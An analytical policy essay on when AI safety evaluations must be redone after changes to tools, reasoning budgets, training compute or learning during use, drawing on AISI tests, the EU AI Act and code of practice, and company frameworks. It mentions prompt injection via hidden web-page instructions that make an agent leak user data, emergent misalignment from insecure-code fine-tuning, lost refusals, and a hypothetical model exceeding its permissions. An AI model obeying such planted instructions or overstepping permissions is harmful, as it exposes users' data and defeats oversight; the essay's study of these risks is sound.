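| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software gains are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI found a gain of about 25% on the same two software tests when going from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Generous limits can't explain the HealthBench result, because its usual limit is tiny and raising it more than 600-fold still barely improved results. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

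Making several attempts can help even when a longer attempt doesn't. On HealthBench, splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. But someone still has to pick the best answer, and models that revised their own answers on this test often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On FrontierMath, by contrast, three of the newer models did better with a single long attempt than with ten short ones.

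It is hard to say which of these tests Larch's biology problems resemble. Designing a DNA sequence on a computer allows a lot of checking, and a tool for running code could help considerably. Advice on keeping a cell culture alive is closer to HealthBench. Quadrupling Larch's reasoning budget could also matter less than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues set their budget at 16,000 tokens per answer because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked there in earlier tests.

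### An early estimate of the gains

Researchers knew before these experiments that a finished model could be improved a great deal at low cost. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure different improvements on one scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a new tool, and a model without the tool would need training compute C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C.

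For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at factual questions and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 with no training at all, though each answer took about ten times as much computing. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5.

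These figures are now dated. They came from other researchers' published results, and each applied only to particular tasks, so Toolformer's 20-fold gain in arithmetic did not extend to everything it did. Current models also do much of this without help, as Claude Fable 5 did with Pokémon.

AISI's later work measures success directly at different token budgets. It supports the conclusion that a model can become much more capable after training ends, but gives little reason to expect the same multiplier across tasks or models. Newer models usually benefit more from a large budget than older ones, so a token limit that was adequate for testing last year's model may understate what this year's can do.

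### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, added tools helped change how OpenAI classified the risk of its products. Three months earlier, OpenAI had concluded that its o3 model was below its High threshold in every category. It then launched ChatGPT agent, a new model from the same family that could operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and read files from a user's other accounts. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

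OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive proof that the agent had reached the threshold and activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent about as good as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. It got four of ten such questions right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also failed on 15 difficult virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

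During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped searching and running code and began answering after a single short period of reasoning, typically about 15 seconds. Its scores on two other biology tests were lower than o3's. SecureBio could not confirm what had changed, but the lower scores are roughly what one would expect if much of the agent's advantage came from its tools and the time to use them.

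The agent was also a newly trained model, and o3 could already browse the web and run code, so tools were not the only difference. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems had told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. OpenAI gave cumulative progress as the reason for its decision. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp", and several increases that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. Under a rule that assessed each change separately, OpenAI might have missed their combined effect. It later gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary treatment.

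The tools also created new ways for safeguards to fail. A web page can contain hidden instructions for an agent to send a user's private data to an attacker. In tests of one such attack, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, while an older browsing product based on o3 resisted 75%. Yet the agent handled ordinary harmful requests at least as well as o3, so a developer who reran only the old refusal tests would not have noticed the problem.

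### A changed model or a poor test?

Suppose Larch solves 31 of the 100 biology problems under the week 1 settings and 55 under the week 6 settings, with the same weights. People disagree about whether such a model has changed or the first test was too weak.

The definition of capability favours the second answer, because it implies that Larch could already solve 55 problems in week 1 and the testers failed to discover it. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test with a small budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Many developers' published tests invite this criticism. When Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation for leading models of 2025, it found details of computing budgets, tools or scaffolds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none from the other five. (The European Union's code of practice gives tools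 and computing budgets as examples of what testers should adjust.)

On the other hand, nobody could have tested Larch in week 1 with a tool that didn't exist yet. The price of running models also changes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Those are different models, but a similar fall in the price of running a single model would let people who could previously afford one attempt afford 50. A developer might reasonably have ignored the 50-attempt result when only a government could pay for that many attempts.

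I think the most useful question is whether outsiders could have made the improvement themselves. Larch's developer planned to let other companies build on the model, and those companies could have connected their own tool for running code, so the week 1 test should have included one. Only the developer can raise the limit on reasoning, so a higher limit is closer to a real change in the product, although a patient user could get some of the benefit by splitting a problem into several requests.

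The old score can't support the release whether the original test was weak or the model has since gained a new tool, but what else the developer has to recheck depends on which of these happened. A weak test casts doubt on every model the company tested the same way, including those already on sale, while a new tool affects only the products that get it.

The answer is clearer for propensities, because longer tasks and more powerful tools give a model more opportunities to misbehave and make each failure more serious. Larch exceeded its permissions in 0.4% of office tasks. If the new settings let it take on tasks ten times as long, and it has the same 0.4% chance of exceeding its permissions in each tenth, the rate per task rises to about 3.9% even though its tendency to misbehave hasn't changed.

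### If every result is a lower bound

OpenAI has adopted a version of the weak-test view as policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats the result of a one-time effort to elicit a capability as a lower bound, because better scaffolds and elicitation methods may later reveal more.

Positive findings are therefore much stronger evidence than negative ones. If Larch scores 55 with a small budget, users with a bigger one can presumably do at least as well, so the finding that it has crossed the threshold of 50 should hold as long as the weights don't change. A score of 31 shows only that Larch can solve at least 31 problems, so strictly speaking, no score below 50 can prove that the model is below the threshold.

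To release a model because it lacks a capability, a developer must therefore also assume how far the true figure could be above the measured one. OpenAI allows for this with safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and a new tool or a larger budget would be an obvious one to include. But the framework doesn't specify the size of the margins, so an outsider can't tell whether a score of 31 would be far enough below a threshold of 50.

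Scores at several token budgets would help show whether a larger budget is likely to change the result. Imagine two models that both score 31 with 16,000 tokens. The first scored 21 with 4,000 tokens and 26 with 8,000, so it gains five points with each doubling. If that continues, it will reach 41 with Larch's new budget of 64,000 and cross the threshold at about 220,000. The second scored 30 with 4,000 tokens and 31 with 8,000, so it has apparently stopped improving. A developer could raise the second model's limit with some confidence but would need to retest the first, though it would be better to have tested it with a larger budget from the start.

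Even a flat curve may reflect a poor scaffold or a missing tool rather than the model's limit. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may find a test's answers online and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Testers need to check for such leaks before they treat a score as the least a model can do.

### Memory and learning during use

Many products now store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The weights stay fixed, but each user gets a slightly different configuration, and testers can try only a sample of these configurations. OpenAI switched memory off when it launched ChatGPT agent, because hidden instructions on a web page might have made the agent reveal what it remembered. Stored notes are fairly easy to handle, because testers can read them, load harmful or misleading ones on purpose, and delete whatever causes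 trouble.

A model whose weights change during use would be much harder to assess. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary programming assistant that learns from each suggestion its users accept or reject. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns that it should usually comply when users object. The refusal results from before its launch then no longer describe its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it or released an update. It may also learn hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons.

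If a model kept learning after release, testers could assess Monday's copy, but users would have a different model by Friday. If it learned separately for each customer, each would have a different model. Testers could test the live version continuously, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. As of January 2026, the initiative judged that the leading models did not learn this way at scale.

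One of its proposals is to require new tests once a model drifts more than a set amount from the version that testers assessed. The limit would have to apply to the total change, as in the FDA's rule for devices. If refusals of dangerous requests fell by a tenth of a percentage point each day, each daily change would be too small to notice, but after six months the rate would be 18 points lower. The measurements would also have to include dangerous requests.

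The initiative also suggests monitoring the parts of the model that produce refusals, which would take fewer resources than testing its answers after every update. It acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. Such monitoring might also miss important changes, since some of Kadadekar's compressed models lost a large share of their refusals while the internal direction associated with refusing hardly changed.

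A more cautious developer could save what the model should learn from use, update the weights in batches, and test each new version before releasing it. The model would learn more slowly, with updates perhaps once a month instead of after every conversation, but testers would again have a fixed version to assess.

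## Can the amount of extra training compute mark a new model?

The amount of extra training compute is a workable basis for deciding who has legal duties for a modified model, but a poor one for deciding whether old test results still apply, because training that uses very little compute can change a model a great deal. The European Union uses compute to assign duties. Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used a related measure to decide when to retest their own models, but both have since turned to other criteria.

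### Why rule-makers count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into setting a model's weights. For most large language models it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can also multiply the number of processors by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved.

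Developers book their processors long before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. Two people with the same records should also calculate about the same amount, but they could disagree about whether a jailbreak test was hard enough. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), officials called compute an imperfect proxy for capability but "currently the best metric for legal certainty". They considered benchmarks too immature for the purpose and wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily.

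### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have to test for severe risks and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also mentions that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes the provider.

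Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a *downstream modifier* (a company that alters another developer's model) becomes a provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

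If the modifier trains all the weights, P is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the rule compares amounts of text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models alike.

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

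| Original model's training compute | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if the modifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × 10²⁴ (no systemic risk) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The original developer's secrecy makes the modifier's line five times lower in the first row and sixty times lower in the second.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the compute threshold in 2025 and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to impose fines began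 in August 2026.

The compute count is also imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. If the estimated ratio of modification compute to original training compute is one third, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.62. The extremes occur when both estimates are off by 30% in opposite directions.

When a company works out whether a distilled model has systemic risk, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. It does count the operations the teacher used to write unpublished training answers, including answers the company threw away, but these are far fewer. A small model can therefore have abilities that took much more compute to create than its own total includes.

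### The original developer's later training

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Larch would legally be the same model in week 6 as in week 1, even if the reinforcement learning in week 2 had used more compute than pre-training. Larch Mini's status is less clear, because it started from another model's weights. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

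The consultation draft of April 2025 would have been stricter. It treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. To count as distinct for the duties on systemic risk, the modification also had to change that risk significantly, which officials would presume if it used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 4% as many processor-hours as pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations, 4% would be 4 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold for that presumption. The final guidelines set no such threshold for the original developer.

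Larch's developer still couldn't assume that its old results carried over just because the law treats Larch as one model. A provider must keep its documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. But the guidelines don't specify how large a change calls for new tests. They leave that to the EU's code of practice, whose criterion is risk, and to the companies' own frameworks. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the guidelines also give no significant explanation of how the duties apply before a model reaches the market. Larch's developer made all its changes before release.

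### Effective compute as a reason to test again

Some companies used to set a compute threshold in their frameworks for assessing their own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. It defined this as a fourfold increase in *effective compute* on automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy asked for it.

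Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Suppose a biology score rises by 5 points each time a developer doubles the compute for pre-training. A new model that scores 10 points higher than the last one, a gain of two doublings, has four times the effective compute, even if the whole gain came from better algorithms. On this scale, a rise like Larch's from 31 to 55 would be 4.8 doublings, or about a 28-fold increase.

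This is a much better guide to danger than a plain count of operations because it depends on what the model can do, but it is harder to measure. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training and called the method an open research question. It admitted that it had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds, so it counted those in months instead. But capability doesn't grow at a steady monthly rate. Davidson and colleagues found that a single new technique can improve performance on some tasks by more than a fourfold increase in training compute would. Larch's five weeks of changes would have fallen well short of the six-month threshold.

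Anthropic's trigger prevented small changes from adding up unnoticed because it compared each model with the last one that had been fully assessed. The EU's rule for modifiers lacks this protection. If five companies in turn each trained a model further using a tenth of its original training compute, they would together add half the original amount, but none of them would cross the rule's threshold.

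Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, had a similar rule. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Its early warning tests were meant to be sensitive enough that a model would trigger them at least one interval before it reached a dangerous level of capability.

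### How the triggers disappeared

Google DeepMind's later frameworks rely on signs of capability. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, uses an "alert threshold" to flag models for closer assessment. The current version, from April 2026, adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, prompt an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

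In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months (Zhu, 2026). In *Silent Revision*, Zhu compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. Anthropic's announcement described the new schedule but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger.

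Zhu counted 86 material changes to Anthropic's commitments in that revision. The announcement clearly identified 28 of them, partly identified 31, including the removal of this trigger, and left out 27. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The totals are somewhat uncertain because Zhu used AI models for much of the classification and no one else has independently repeated it. The removal of the trigger is easier to verify because anyone can compare the two versions.

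A fixed schedule is simple to check and doesn't depend on a measurement that Anthropic never fully worked out. But on its own it wouldn't catch a sudden jump in capability between two reports, which the fourfold trigger could have caught.

Other companies have also removed numbers from their frameworks. The South Korean company Naver used to promise an early assessment if a model's performance increased sixfold. In July 2026, it replaced this promise with criteria based on context, use and impact. In June 2026, xAI replaced its 50% limit on dishonest answers with a general statement about acceptable risk. Broader criteria may fit the risk better, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has met them.

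### Six million times below the line

The main objection to any compute line is that harmful changes can cost almost nothing. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, can appear after fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 6,000 examples. If each example is 500 tokens long, that is 3 million tokens, and the compute is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

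The fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, is nearly six million times the compute used for the fine-tuning. A model with 32 billion weights may well not be in that class, but the lower fallback threshold, a third of 10²³, is still about 58,000 times the fine-tuning compute. At the processor speed the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, a single processor would take about 20 minutes to do the fine-tuning and more than 200 years to reach a third of 10²⁵.

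Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't separate harmful training from harmless training. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code takes as much compute as fine-tuning on 6,000 equally long examples of secure code, but only the insecure code made models broadly misaligned. A threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code training would also cover the secure-code training and almost every hobbyist's project.

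Training that uses less compute than the threshold can also make a model much more capable. Measured in processor-hours, the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero so much better at mathematics used about a ninth of the compute that an outside company would have needed to use to become a provider. Other important changes, such as adding a tool, need no training.

### A line for assigning duties

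Defenders of the one-third rule can reply that it was designed to allocate legal duties, not to detect changes in behaviour. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission explains that it set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would not make anyone a provider. It would be impractical for a company that fine-tunes a model for 20 minutes to run weeks of tests for biological weapons risks. The guidelines justify the new duties above the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy took a similar approach, allowing a margin for people who might fine-tune its models through Anthropic's own products or steal the weights.

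This is a good answer to anyone who wants to use the rule to decide whether Larch needs new tests, since the Commission never offered it for that. It is less convincing for models with published weights. Their developers can foresee that someone will train the refusals away but can't stop it, and the person who does it uses far less compute than the rule's threshold.

The Commission also chose this threshold because it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. It offers no evidence that smaller modifications won't. Because the criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines call for judgement in each case, the Commission could perhaps treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as significant. Its published answers suggest otherwise, because they describe modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original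 compute.

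## Which rules ask whether the risk has changed?

The European Union's code of practice has the most direct test of whether the risk has changed. Signatories must reassess a model when they have good reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, however little compute the change took. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar but looser rules in their own safety frameworks. California's law on frontier models relies on the phrase "substantially modified" but doesn't define it. In each case, the developer is the first and often the only one to judge whether a change matters.

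### One model, many versions

The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

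The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical key performance indicators and tightened reporting duties instead, so the final text depends heavily on what companies write down and how well they justify it.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter's glossary allows one "model" to have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, given different tools or fitted with different safeguards. When a company assesses risk, "model" normally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. When it compares two models, the word means a single version of each.

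Larch in week 1, Larch in week 6 and the helpful-only version would therefore all count as one model. The developer couldn't avoid a reassessment by arguing that an update is too small to make a new model, because the duty to reassess doesn't depend on whether the model is new. Its report to regulators also has to list the versions on sale and explain how their safeguards and risks differ, so it couldn't describe only the safest one.

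### When the justification fails

Before a company releases a model, it gives a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. In the report, the company has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

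1. One of the conditions in the report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will. (Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools.) Further post-training, additional tools and more computing during use are named as possible causes.
3. People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
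4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong, for instance because testing methods have improved.

Under the fifth ground, a justification can fail even if the model has not changed. If better elicitation showed that Larch could have solved 55 biology problems all along, the developer would have to update its report, just as if it had trained the model further.

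To update the document, the company must go through the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, though it may reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the process before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

The most capable models on the market also need an updated report every six months. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or new tools, among other things.

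Suppose Larch's developer had released the model in week 1 and made the later changes while it was on sale. Its justification was that Larch scored 31 in biology, well below the threshold of 50, and rarely exceeded its permissions.

| Change | Would the developer have to update its report? |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Probably, if it brought the biology score near 50 or changed how often Larch exceeds its permissions |
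| Refusal training | Probably not for biology, because the justification never relied on refusals |
| New system prompt | Only if Larch behaved materially worse under it |
| Compression to 8 bits | Probably not |
| Larger reasoning budget and a tool for running code | Yes, because the biology score rises to 55 |

Most of these rules depend on a measurement. Further post-training is a reason to update the report only if it materially changes the model, and the developer has to run tests to find out whether it has.

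In the original story, all of Larch's changes came before release, so the developer would have owed the AI Office a full assessment of the product it was about to sell. The week 1 results would probably not have been enough. Samwald and colleagues require testers to match the tools and scaffolds that the company is planning or considering for the model. If the developer was already considering the code tool in week 1, the biology test should have included it.

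A full reassessment is slow. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, much longer than the Frontier Model Forum's usual estimate for a close study. A developer on a six-week schedule would therefore have a strong incentive to call a change immaterial.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the code offers a shortcut for a model that is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. Campos had this provision in mind when discussing families of large and small models.

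The shortcut starts from a *safe reference model*. This model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. A model that went on sale before the code was published also qualifies. The company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, along with its other characteristics, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

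A second model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
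3. No known difference between the models, including in tools, propensities or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and the company has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking.

Larch as released in week 6 would fail in biology even if the week 1 version had become a valid reference model. Its score rose from 31 to 55, which violates the second condition. The new tool and the larger reasoning budget are known differences that could increase the risk, which violates the third.

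Larch Mini is a harder case. If it scores 22 in biology and below Larch on every other relevant benchmark, it easily meets the second condition. But distilled models often lose some of their teacher's refusals, so the developer would have to check the safeguards before claiming that it meets the third. It might also fail the first condition, because a model that is cheap to run in many copies at once might allow attacks that would be too expensive with the larger one. Samwald and colleagues list this scalability as a possible source of risk.

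The second condition is harder to meet when there are many benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally capable, and the developer sets a margin on each benchmark that the newer model would exceed by chance 2% of the time. With 20 independent benchmarks, the newer model would exceed at least one margin about a third of the time. The code permits the developer to argue that the increase was minor and harmless, but this would again be the developer's own judgement.

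The rules for reference models limit gradual increases in risk. A company that skipped parts of the assessment for a second model apparently can't use that model as the reference for a third, because a reference model released since the code's publication must have been through the full process. Ten small increases in risk would therefore all be measured against the same reference model. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

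The exemption for older models has looser conditions. A company can use its own model from before July 2025 as a reference, even if that model never passed the code's tests, as long as the company has no reason to think it unsafe. This matters little for frontier models, which are now far more capable than anything on sale then, but it could spare a company a good deal of testing on a small new model.

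A company that wants to use the shortcut can adapt a sample framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The sample is based on the code and has one section on similarly safe or safer models and another on the timing of assessments. METR cautions that it doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated product with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. The framework names four examples:

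- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- AI agents that substantially extend what such systems can do, even if OpenAI uses them only internally
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights or allowing fine-tuning, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

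The third example is a useful one, because it applies to changes that leave the weights as they were.

The fourth is harder to apply, because a company usually has to test a model to discover that its capabilities have increased unexpectedly. A footnote adds that if OpenAI has found a model to be below its High threshold, versions it later distils, fine-tunes or quantizes will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is a sensible starting assumption for quantization but a weaker one for fine-tuning, given how much a short period of further training raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores.

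Under a rule like OpenAI's, Larch's developer would have to estimate in week 2 whether further training could plausibly raise the biology score from 31 to 50. Gains like those in the programming studies would leave the score in the 40s, so the developer might reasonably decide not to retest. It could then make the same decision about the tool and the reasoning budget in week 6, and miss that the changes together took Larch over the threshold.

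OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), describes how the company meets the European code. It still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. It follows the code's Measure 7.6 closely but not exactly. Measure 7.6 lets a company skip the six-monthly update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged (Samwald et al.). OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI could therefore skip the update for a model that had become more deceptive or gained new tools without becoming more capable.

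OpenAI also promises to update reports only for models that fall under the AI Act. Its examples of a material change include post-training and new integrations, but not additional tools or more computing power during use. The release of an updated model is one possible trigger for lighter tests, so those tests could happen after customers already have the model. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter.

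Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the code's wording. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks.

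To find out whether the first is true, the company checks snapshots after each round of post-training. It considers where the snapshot came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may then run short automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares the new snapshot with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger another full assessment.

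This procedure would suit Larch's training in week 2, though general benchmarks might miss an improvement confined to hacking. It suits the later changes less well, because adding a system prompt or tool doesn't involve a round of post-training. Google DeepMind tries to allow for such changes by testing models with the scaffolds and computing budgets that products are likely to use. But both parts of the test for a substantial modification concern capability, so an update that made a model much more willing to deceive people but no more capable would not count. Google DeepMind would have to catch it through other checks, such as monitoring after release.

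Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't define this phrase, which replaced the earlier threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute. For models used only inside the company, the criterion is risk, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that such a model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has analysed before.

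A public release that is no more capable than its predecessor but behaves much worse would not trigger the separate analysis. It would still appear in Anthropic's next regular Risk Report, and Anthropic normally issues a system card with a new model. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards consistent with its last Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It would therefore have to account for switching off an output filter, even if the model stayed the same.

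### "Substantially modified" in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers have to decide whether a week of reinforcement learning is substantial and whether adding a tool counts as modifying the model.

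The EU's AI Act defines a similar term, "substantial modification," in Article 3(23). It means a change made after an AI system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

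Under this definition, as under the code, the basic question is whether the earlier assessment still supports the earlier conclusion. But the definition applies to AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the high-risk rules it refers to don't govern general-purpose models. A company that retrained Larch to sort job applications might have to consider the definition, while Larch's developer would consult the code.

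Companies' frameworks can influence how legislators write these laws. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act. If companies leave key terms vague, legislators who borrow from their frameworks may do the same. OpenAI's Model Reports for Europe already serve as its transparency reports for California. That could lead OpenAI to apply the more detailed European criteria in both places, but its promise to update the reports covers only models subject to European law.

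### Two point releases from 2025

Developers often mark a modest update with a decimal in the version number, and such *point releases* show how these rules work in practice.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. When it added the model to ChatGPT a month later, it said GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

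That is a fair argument about capability, and it resembles the code's later provision for similarly safe models. But it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 tends to behave. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, made GPT-4.1 misaligned far more often than it did the older GPT-4o. Neither the comparison with o3 nor a rule based only on capability would have revealed this difference.

Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4.1 differently in August 2025. It concluded that the model met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition for a comprehensive assessment under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force. It ran safety tests anyway and published the results as an addendum to the earlier model's system card. Readers could see which rule Anthropic had applied and check its conclusion against at least some evidence.

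More recent point releases have had much fuller testing. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for both dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. Mythos 5.1 took far fewer harmful actions than Mythos 5, which is good evidence that a version number is a poor guide to how much testing an update needs.

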